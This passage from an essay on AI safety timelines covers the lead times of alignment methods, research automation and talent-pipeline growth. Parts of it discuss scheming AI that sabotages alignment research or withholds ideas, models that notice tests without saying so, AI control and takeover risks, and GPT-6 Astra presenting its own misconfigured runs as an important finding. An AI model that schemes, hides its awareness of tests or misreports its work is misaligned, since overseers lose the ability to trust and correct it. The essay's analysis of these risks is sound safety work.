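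The model can also express Christiano's disagreement with Soares, because *P* can differ between fields. Capabilities work usually has a score to improve, which makes it easier to divide the work and tell which results to keep, while conceptual work on alignment often has no such score. If *P* is lower for alignment, adding many AI researchers would help capabilities more than alignment, and the gap that worries Soares would widen.

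Nobody has good estimates of *P*. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so the history of technology gives little evidence about the other limit. He proposes an experiment that gives larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Researchers could see at what size the extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. His underlying paper also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT training. Improvements that work independently could have been found at the same time, but those that depend on one another probably had to come in order.

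Both would cost little compared with what companies spend on AI research. But they would provide less evidence about alignment, because training efficiency is easy to measure and the alignment work that Soares considers most serial is the hardest to measure.

### Learning from human feedback, 2017 to 2026

The histories of two alignment methods give a rough idea of how long it takes to get from a first paper to practical use. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose invention Christiano led at OpenAI. People compare pairs of a model's outputs and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

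Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training models from human comparisons in June 2017. They used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019 and used it to improve summaries in 2020. In January 2022, four years and seven months after the first paper, OpenAI made models trained this way the default for developers using its API. It released ChatGPT that November.

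More alignment researchers could have shortened only part of that time. In 2017 no language model was good enough to be worth training to follow instructions. Researchers needed models like GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020, before they could do the work on feedback.

Training on feedback from people or from other AI models is now routine. It made models useful much sooner than it made them reliable. The difficulty is getting good behaviour learned in training to carry over to new situations (generalisation). Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that training on cases close to a test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on separate audits. Such training is risky because it makes the test less likely to reveal a problem that remains.

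Training carried over better when Anthropic used stories about AIs behaving admirably and documents about its constitution, a statement of how Claude should act. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of principles before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on the principles in the documents.

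Progress on generalisation is still patchy. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The method reached customers in less than five years, but after more than nine it still doesn't generalise dependably enough to be a safety measure for far more capable systems, so its lead time hasn't ended if we count until it works.

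### Sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2026

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Single neurons, the model's basic units, seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at any time. People can often recognise what a feature stands for, such as a particular city or a mistake in code.

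Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published early results on sparse autoencoders in December 2022, using toy data and a small language model. Two larger studies of small language models followed in autumn 2023. In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that customers were already using. By September 2025, two years and nine months after the first report, Anthropic was using sparse autoencoders, among other tools, to check Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. Part of that work examined whether the model could tell when it was being tested. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, presented it as an influential case in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

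Sparse autoencoders became useful faster than RLHF did, but they didn't need to be as reliable. Auditors can use an imperfect tool alongside others and check its results, whereas a training method affects everything a model does.

Sparse autoencoders have a mixed standing in 2026. In March 2025, Nanda's team reported that they did worse than a simpler technique at detecting harmful requests. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team described its turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models towards problems it could tackle directly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool". But in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) question the reason for inventing them, arguing that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier researchers assumed. In their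 tests, using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, but neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

This looks like a small version of the pattern Soares described, in which a field builds on a doubtful idea and newcomers later question it. Here it took about four years rather than a generation. Researchers could test the idea on real models and quickly find where it fell short, which the mathematicians and physicists in Soares's account often couldn't do.

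A newer method reached practical use even faster. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in ordinary sentences and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before publishing the method in May, Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Twenty people wrote the paper, so researchers who work on existing models can evidently combine their efforts, even if the visionaries Soares had in mind can't.

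At the pace of the two older methods, a research direction that starts in December 2026 would come into use between the autumn of 2029 and the summer of 2031. That is too late if the fastest forecasts are right, but well before Ord's median of 2038. This estimate is probably optimistic for the average research direction, because it leaves out those that never came into use.

Research teams are already acting as though time is short. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but has shifted over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This shift makes sense if the fast forecasts are right. But if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2038, there will have been time for twelve years of work that must be done in sequence, and the teams best placed to begin it will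 have spent the first of those years on something else.

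## Which preparations can be left for AI to do later

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains why some work can wait, using the example of a charity that pays chemists to search for new drugs by hand. The charity makes a difference only until AI can search much faster, because AI would then find the same drugs anyway.

They estimate that once AI systems do as much research as people do, AI research labour would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research labour grows by about 4%. At those rates, AI would do as much in the first year as all human researchers now do in about seven and a half years. This counts labour rather than results, and Trammell's limit on parallel research may mean that much of it is wasted. But even a fraction of it would far exceed a few extra years of human work.

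Starting a preparation early gains the time between when people would finish it and when AI would have finished it. If people can complete it in 2028 and AI could complete it in 2029, starting now gives one extra year of use. That year matters a great deal if the danger arrives in 2028 and hardly at all if it arrives in 2035.

Some people argue that alignment is the only preparation worth making now. They reason that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, so no other preparation would matter, and an aligned one could solve the remaining problems itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree, and describe four situations in which waiting for AI to solve those problems fails.

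### When waiting fails

A danger may arrive before the AI that could deal with it. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. More capable systems built later couldn't restore the balance of power, because the group would control those too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this risk to come earlier than the risk of AI taking over by itself, since a takeover is easier when the AI is helping people who already have some power. Sometimes people can delay the danger. If states agreed not to send probes to settle other star systems for now, they would have time to ask better AI how to govern space.

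The opportunity to make some preparations may also close before AI can help with them. Countries are working out norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. AI might write a much better agreement in 2030, but by then states may have little reason to reopen one they had recently signed.

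AI can't do much to speed up some processes. States take years to negotiate treaties, and people take years to learn a subject well enough to make decisions about it. An American president elected in November 2028 would normally stay in office until January 2033, however much AI improves. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speed-up in technology to technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI does little to shorten the minimum time that preparations like these need, so the latest safe date to start them stays about the same.

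Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, and they could agree that the winner will keep 80% of the resources superintelligence brings and give the loser 20%. If each country values a share of the resources at the square root of that share, a fifth is worth nearly half as much as the whole. With even chances of winning, the deal is worth about 0.67 to each country, compared with 0.5 for a race in which the winner keeps everything. A country gains from signing as long as it puts its own chance of winning below about 81%, but once it has won, it would only lose by sharing.

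The numbers are invented, but the reasoning comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who also apply it within countries. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should control the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain power from AI, those people will have more reason and more means to resist limits on that power.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems can wait. They expect nanotechnology and technologies for reshaping people's preferences to come late, and see limited value in preparing for them now, beyond having a few people learn about them. Most of their reasons against waiting concern institutions, agreements and the people in charge. They say less against postponing research, so whether research can wait depends more on how much time AI saves.

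### Where AI has saved time

AI has saved the most time so far in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

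AI also does this work cheaply. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, most of them full solutions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that each took about three hours of computing on average and very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 each. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model got results on about 9%. That is remarkable for mathematics as a whole, but a planner who needed one particular problem solved couldn't have counted on an answer.

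Software offers an example where the whole lead time is known. Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, was 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes his estimate that a small team would need a full year to do this by hand. In May 2026 Sumner did it in 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5, using $165,000 worth of AI. He discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that he works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun five months earlier.

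Users had to wait longer than 11 days. In late July, Lockwood (2026) pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, a sceptical look at the project, that there was still no stable release. It came on 20 August (*Bun 1.4*, Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), between fifteen and sixteen weeks after the rewrite began. That is less than a third of the year Sumner had expected, but AI sped up the whole project much less than the programming, as Amdahl's law predicts when only one stage becomes faster. The release also contained many other changes, so the rewrite may not explain all of the wait.

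### Why checkable work speeds up most

Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof, and Bun already had a large set of tests, which the programmer Simon Willison calls crucial to the rewrite. The tests were written in TypeScript, a separate language, so they could check the Rust version as easily as the Zig one.

Mechanical checks save time because nobody has to look at the failed attempts. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of success, so that sixty attempts give about a 95% chance that at least one works. This may take an afternoon if a computer can check the attempts, but it may take two months if an expert needs a day to judge each one, and more AI labour won't shorten that. Developers can also train the next model on the results of mechanical checks, which helps explain the gap that Kapoor and colleagues see between checkable and open-ended work.

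Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for replacing human judges with AI.

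A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI saves 65% of the time. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work, and that somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. In an earlier round of the test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In safety research, a mistake like this could make a dangerous model look harmless.

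Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, and the models are improving quickly. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre, and Epoch has dropped one task, making basic charts, because AI now usually gets it right the first time and staff leave part of that work to it. But at the end of 2026 a planner can count on AI to save a lot of time only where there is a good way to check its work.

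### Whether deep theory still takes decades

Soares expects the deepest theoretical work on alignment to take decades, largely because comparable work in other fields did. AI's results in mathematics weaken that inference. In mid-2025 the best AI systems were matching the world's best high-school students in competitions, and about sixteen months later AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. People had worked on the hypothesis for more than 150 years, but proving it evidently didn't require that much serial work. A problem can stay open for decades because it is hard for humans, even if solving it doesn't inherently take that long.

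But a proof isn't immediately useful. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies the limits of computation, knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects some uses to follow once mathematicians have understood the new ideas, unless people leave that to AI too. If people want to understand a theory of alignment before they rely on it for their safety, they will need time to study it, even if AI finds it quickly.

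The other difficulty is knowing whether a theory is right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Like Soares, he uses the example of Einstein's theory of relativity, but he points out that physicists could test its predictions no matter how Einstein arrived at the theory. AI could quickly propose many such theories, and experiments could eliminate the bad ones.

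A theory of alignment that leads to proofs, or to predictions about how real models behave, might therefore take years rather than decades. But no proof checker or experiment can settle questions such as what it would mean for a superintelligence to have good values, so AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence that it will answer them soon. A theory of alignment could still take decades, but the history of science no longer gives much reason to treat that as the minimum.

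### Carlsmith on automated alignment research

Automated alignment research is AI safety research done largely by AI systems. Carlsmith thinks it is essential if AI also automates capabilities research, because human safety researchers would be too few and too slow to keep up. His milestone is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

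Carlsmith argues that such a system can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify. So anyone who believes people could solve the whole problem unaided should also believe they could build such a system. He thinks building one is probably much easier, and that the remaining work would then go faster. People could keep supervising the AIs doing the research and step in when they saw a problem.

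Whether this works depends on how well people can judge what the AI produces. Carlsmith compares three ways of judging research:

| How people judge the work | Example in alignment | Outlook for automation |
|---|---|---|
| By a number that should go up or down | Reducing how often a model deceives users on a benchmark | Best |
| By experiments and their interpretation, as in biology or physics | Studying how a model's training affects its behaviour in new situations | Fairly good |
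| By thinking and arguing about it | Arguing that a new system is safe enough to release | Most doubtful |

People have a good record of judging experimental science, where experts often come to agree. Their record is much weaker in what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where disagreements can last indefinitely. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP mostly needs the kind of experimental work researchers already do, though he expects a safe superintelligence will need conceptual work too.

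So he would automate the experiments first. AI researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to judge arguments, for instance by having AI systems debate each other or by splitting a hard question into easier ones. They could also improve the tools for looking inside models. This would help people decide how far to trust an AI's conceptual work when they can't check it. People often trust a human colleague's work because they know she is trying to get things right, and such evidence is harder to get about an AI.

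*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) supports the first part of this plan. It describes how AI researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 found the fixes that Anthropic announced in August for ten kinds of failure. The AI researchers read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip and used the benchmark scores to improve it. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used in this process, in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

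Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and the best AI methods beat theirs. Giving the AIs human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. Eight hours is very little time for research, so people might do better in a month. But a developer that wants to reduce a known and measurable failure quickly can already leave much of the work to AI.

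Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks for them existed. They contrast these failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as finding information that a model has but doesn't reveal. They cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that using AIs to do such research could be dangerous because people might miss the AIs' errors. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the conceptual work that worries Carlsmith most.

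### Whether unaligned AI can be trusted with alignment

Critics object that the AI doing this research may itself be misaligned. It might be scheming (pretending to cooperate while seeking power), in which case it could sabotage its research so that later systems share its aims, or hold back its best ideas. These critics conclude that people must make more progress on alignment themselves before AI can safely take over the work.

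Carlsmith sees three possible responses to the risk of scheming. The AI systems may not scheme, particularly if they resemble today's models or work only on short tasks without long-term goals of their own. If they do scheme, researchers may be able to detect it or train it out. As a last resort, people could use systems they suspect of scheming, but only for work they can check thoroughly, and only until they have built something more trustworthy. Carlsmith finds this last option frightening and says it would be better to look for another plan, such as slowing AI development.

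The objection is weaker where people can check the work well. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a person can repeat an experiment that an AI reports. The objection is much stronger for arguments about whether a system is safe, because a skilled schemer would try to make a bad argument convincing. Even an honest AI can mislead people in such arguments, as GPT-6 Astra did about its failed runs. So AI can take over much of experimental alignment research now, but nobody has shown that people can rely on it to decide when a system is safe. A plan that leaves that decision to AI should include a way to stop if the AI turns out to be untrustworthy.

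Carlsmith also warns that a trustworthy automated alignment researcher might arrive too late, after AI has automated capabilities research, or might get too little computing power and staff. He therefore thinks limits on the pace of AI development would remain extremely important even if automated alignment research succeeds.

### Making AI labour useful sooner

People can still prepare now for tasks they leave to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend work that would let AI help sooner, and argue that gaining even a few months could matter a great deal when everything else is moving fast.

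Their growth estimate shows why. Suppose a safety team needs six months to prepare before it can use AI researchers, and starts preparing only when AI labour has caught up with human labour. If AI labour grows 25-fold a year, the team misses only about a sixth of the first year's AI labour, because most of that labour comes in the second half of the year. But it also loses six months for work that has to be done in sequence, and more AI labour later can't fully make up for that.

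Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train AI on and few experts to give feedback. Laboratories could prepare data now by recording their failed experiments and how experienced researchers criticised them. These records would be hard to reconstruct later.

Somebody also has to turn vague problems into clear ones. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, so Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved, though people had solved some of them years before. Alignment has few comparable lists, and compiling one takes the kind of judgement that AI lacked in Epoch's test.

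Ways to check results are probably the most valuable preparation, given how much Bun's rewrite relied on its tests. Epoch AI has collected unsolved mathematical problems for which a computer program can check any proposed solution. In alignment, the equivalent is a test for a failure that developers can't yet measure. A poor test could do harm, because AI researchers would find ways to pass it without fixing the failure. Designing a good test may therefore take several rounds of trial and error, which is a reason to begin before AI researchers are ready to use it.

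Governments face a different obstacle because their own rules may still prevent them from using AI when it becomes able to help them. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention procurement rules and worries about confidential data, and suggest simplifying the rules and building systems that can be shown to be secure enough for sensitive work. Officials may also distrust AI advice or ignore it when they dislike it, just as they often choose human advisers for loyalty. If a ministry needs two years to approve a system and get its staff used to it, starting now with models that are already useful makes it less likely that the ministry will still be doing this when it most needs the advice.

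## People: how fast a field can grow

AI may eventually do most of the labour in safety research, but people will still have to choose the questions, judge the answers and run the organisations that act on them. The number of people who do this work well grows slowly, because much of their skill comes from practice.

In 2025, only about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, according to a rough count of staff at more than a hundred organisations. A curve fitted to the same data shows technical staff growing by about 21% a year since 2010, a rate that doubles their number in just over three and a half years.

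That growth rate is shaky. The staff numbers are guesses from team pages and published work, and they leave out people who do safety research at universities and companies under another name. The count also uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers appear in the data from 2010. This makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. An earlier count found about 300 technical staff in 2022, which would mean the field doubled in three years, growing 26% a year. But that comparison probably overstates growth, because the later count included organisations that the earlier one missed.

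Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he estimates that the number of working researchers grows by 25% a year. He would like the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, but at that rate it would grow only sixfold. Growing tenfold would take 33% a year, and growing a hundredfold would take 78%.

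Individual teams can grow much faster than that. In a January 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling. Teams can hire people trained by other organisations, while the field as a whole has to train new people or attract them from elsewhere.

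### From first interest to leading research

The slowest route into the field is a doctorate. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and manage a team, from contributors, who carry the projects out. The vast majority of leads have a doctorate, but contributors often manage without one. In the United States, people who received computing doctorates in 2024 had typically spent 5.7 years in their programmes, and their median age was nearly 31, according to official statistics in NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. At that pace, someone who starts in autumn 2027 will finish in 2033.

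A fellowship is much quicker. MATS's main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. About 80% of those who apply get one, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. For summer 2026, MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median fellow is 27, that about 15% have a doctorate and that 20% haven't yet finished a first degree.

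Applications for that summer closed in January and the fellowship began in June, so applicants waited longer to start than the fellowship lasted. With the extension, a successful applicant finishes training 14 to 20 months after applying. Part of this is idle time that a programme could cut by selecting faster or starting more often. MATS (2026) has added an autumn round, for a total of three fellowships a year.

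Most fellows then find work in the field. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, suggests a share of around 80%. However, it includes only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni.

A 2025 survey of MATS alumni gives a more favourable picture. In each cohort, between 83% and 100% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation. But only 123 people answered, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. The survey is more useful as evidence about timing. Only 33 to 40% of respondents from the two newest cohorts had published anything since their fellowship, compared with 64 to 100% from earlier cohorts. Each cohort had at most twenty respondents, but the gap suggests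 that results often take a year or more to appear.

Thirty-two respondents also said the fellowship had given them research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor. So part of the benefit is proof of ability, and some fellows may have had the ability before they arrived. Employers could get that proof sooner through four-week work trials, which some told MATS they would like. These trials could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

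A short trial can show whether someone works well in a particular team, but it shows little about whether they can work independently. Employers in the same interviews said that even three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. There are no good figures for how long new employees take to become independent or to start supervising others.

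### Policy specialists

The path into policy has fewer defined stages. Employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive, or how officials actually make policy. Candidates can read about some of this, but working in or close to government is the main way they learn to judge when a proposal has a chance and to build relationships with people who disagree with them.

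The government's schedule also limits how quickly people can gain that experience. Each American Congress lasts two years, so even a talented assistant needs four years to follow two of them from beginning to end. A fellowship can place her in a congressional office sooner, but it can't speed up legislation. In its review of the evidence on hiring, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) points out that some posts also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and that most are in a few capitals.

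The review gives a rough guess that 15 to 20 policy fellowships turn out several hundred people a year, and its findings on policy are less certain than those on any other part of the field. MATS also interviewed few policy employers. The limited evidence suggests a need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both government and the technology. An official with ten years in a ministry already has the knowledge that takes longest to acquire. Teaching her enough about AI to be useful would plausibly take months, though she would have to keep that knowledge up to date.

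### Why newcomers wait for mentors

Fellowships now produce junior researchers faster than employers can hire them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice the field's entire workforce in the 2025 count. Some people do more than one fellowship, so the number of newcomers is smaller, but still very large for a field of this size.

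The main obstacle is a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise, according to the 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Employers therefore look for people who can work alone from the start, and they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. Capable newcomers are unlikely to be hired if nobody in the field has worked with them.

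MATS describes these findings as impressions from interviews. Kidd's comments to The Cognitive Revolution support them. He said that some managers at AI companies have 10 to 20 direct reports, and that fast-growing teams want recruits who can soon lead others. But the fellowship itself has no shortage of people offering to mentor. MATS reported 20 mentors for 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, and it had about 100 for 120 fellows in summer 2026. For winter 2026 it accepted only 27% of those who offered to mentor.

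The most likely explanation is that supervising a fellow for one summer takes far less time than managing an employee for years. If so, the shortage is mainly in permanent jobs, and more fellowships won't relieve it. Some large organisations, however, told MATS that their senior staff had time to supervise more people, but they couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits. An organisation can decide to lift such a limit without first spending years training people.

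### A model of the delay

The shortage is hard to fix quickly because new mentors come from people whom earlier mentors trained. Suppose that each mentor trains 0.4 future mentors a year, or two every five years, and that nobody joins from outside. If *M*(*t*) is the number of mentors in year *t*, and trainees need *d* years before they can mentor others, then

*M*(*t* + 1) = *M*(*t*) + 0.4 · *M*(*t* − *d*)

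If the number of mentors grows at a steady rate *g*, this becomes *g*(1 + *g*)^*d* = 0.4, which gives the following results.

| Delay before trainees can mentor (years) | Growth per year | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 2.6 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 22% | 3.5 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 18% | 4.3 | 14.1 |

The inputs are assumptions, since nobody has measured how many future mentors each mentor trains or how long that takes. The 22% figure is close to the field's estimated growth, but this isn't evidence for a three-year delay, because other pairs of inputs would fit just as well. The model also leaves out departures. If a tenth of mentors leave every year, growth with a three-year delay falls from 22% to 16%.

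The model is still useful for comparing two remedies. With a three-year delay before trainees become mentors, doubling the number of people each mentor trains would raise growth to 34%. If funders did this in December 2026, the extra mentors wouldn't start to appear until the end of 2029. Cutting the delay to one year would raise growth to 31%, which is nearly as good in the long run, and it would help sooner because people already in training could start mentoring earlier.

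Employers suggested changes to MATS that might shorten the delay. Fellows could practise on the large shared codebases that companies use, and policy fellows could work inside congressional offices and agencies instead of writing papers on their own. Mentors could also fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's judgment, speed and independence, so that the next employer doesn't have to reassess them.

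Training more people per mentor might lower the standard, and Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders* set off an argument about whether this has already happened. Kidd thinks fellowships can grow and still keep weak candidates out. In the replies, he points out that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings and coding test scores have risen. One critic answered that the typical fellow has got worse, and that half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival, which Kidd disputes. The critic also argued that a prestigious programme attracts people who are good at passing its tests, so a falling acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality.

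Kidd and his critic disagree partly about what the field is short of. Kidd's measures mostly capture skill at machine learning experiments, while his critic wants people with their own understanding of the whole problem. Kidd accepts that the share of each cohort who could start new research directions seems to have fallen, though he thinks their number has grown. If Soares is right that alignment depends on a few such people, the field's overall growth rate is a poor measure of progress on the serial work.

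### Redirecting people who already have the skills

A field can also recruit experts who trained for something else, as the Manhattan Project did with physicists. If 50 experienced outsiders join a field with 100 mentors, the field immediately gains about as many mentors as two years of training would add at 22% annual growth.

80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people switch into the field from other quantitative fields in less than a year, though others may need several years to prepare. Google DeepMind's safety team's rough test for research engineers was whether they could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, or about two to three months of full-time work. Daniel Ziegler left a machine learning doctorate at Stanford that might have taken six years, spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI, and got the job. These are success stories,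 and there are no figures for how many people try to switch and fail.

Published research suggests redirection on a much larger scale. The three main machine learning conferences accepted 9 papers on AI safety in 2019. In 2026, two of them accepted 999, more than a hundred times as many. The conferences had also grown, so safety's share of accepted papers rose only about 25-fold, from 0.3% to 8.3%. Even so, the number of safety papers nearly doubled each year, while the number of technical safety staff apparently grew by about a fifth a year.

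Most of the new papers came from outside the field's organisations. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one. The other 804 came mostly from researchers with no such link, many of whom presumably already knew how to do machine learning research.

Some of these researchers may have changed only how they describe their work. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so an author who once presented a technique as a general improvement could enter the count by describing it as a way to make models safer. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) make up 53% of safety papers since 2019, and many researchers would have worked on these topics anyway. Relabelling is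 a poor explanation for the papers on scheming, monitoring and tests for dangerous abilities, because those topics hardly existed in 2019, but they make up only 6% of the total.

Finding out how much is relabelling would require following individual authors to see whether their work changed. Even if most of it is relabelling, the effect could still be large. If three-quarters of the 804 outside papers in 2026 were old work under a new name, the remaining 200 or so would still outnumber the 150 from the field's own organisations.

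However, redirected researchers may not go where the need is greatest. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers concern AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. The number is low partly because control researchers often publish outside the big conferences, but academics also have good reasons to choose safety topics close to their existing work. Funders who want them to take up more distant topics will probably have to pay for the months in which they learn and publish little.

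Redirection works best for skills that are common elsewhere. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board called for information security skills, which many people at banks and technology firms already have. Safety organisations can also hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field. Senior management posts are much harder to fill, because organisations usually want both long experience and a commitment to the field's aims, and most candidates have only one. Running a fellowship or advising donors also takes knowledge of the field that no other job provides.

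### How AI tools change who is needed

AI is making experienced people more valuable. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" within three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build whole features on their own. Senior engineers got far more out of these tools than juniors. The senior engineers noticed bad designs and told the AI how to improve them, while juniors often accepted poor code that someone later had to rewrite.

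The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work, and more people who can choose good research questions, judge AI's work and deal with other people. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that he expects managers to be the most sought-after group within a year or two. These are forecasts by people in the field, and MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 report on hiring needs held up. But they fit the models' weak results on research tasks in Epoch AI's tests.

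Junior researchers have traditionally developed judgment by running experiments for someone more senior, seeing what went wrong and trying again. An employer that gives this work to AI saves money and its senior staff's time, but fewer people gain the experience they need to become senior themselves. In the model, this means each mentor trains fewer future mentors. The field would notice the drop only years later.

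AI might also help people learn faster. A junior researcher whose agents finish an experiment in a day can see the results of many more choices in a year than one who spends weeks on the code. Kidd thinks young people have an advantage with the newest tools because they use them constantly. Whether junior researchers develop good judgment sooner depends on somebody pointing out their mistakes, which again takes a mentor's time.

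Whether it is worth training someone from the beginning depends on how much time is left before transformative AI. A student who applies for a fellowship at the end of 2026 might be supervising others by about 2031, if they first need two or three years in a job. On the fastest forecasts, AI will outperform the best experts before then, and an experienced security engineer who switches fields in 2027 will be far more useful than the student. If transformative AI arrives in 2038, Ord's median, the student will have had about seven years to train others, some of whom will be mentors themselves.

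## Public institutions: staff come quickly, authority slowly

A government can move skilled people into public service within months. But even a well-staffed institute may be unable to access the models it exists to test, or to act when it finds that one is dangerous.

A public institution needs a mandate, a budget, staff, access to whatever it has to inspect, and legal powers to use when somebody refuses. It also needs a record of sound work, because companies and foreign governments have little reason to act on the findings of a body they don't know.

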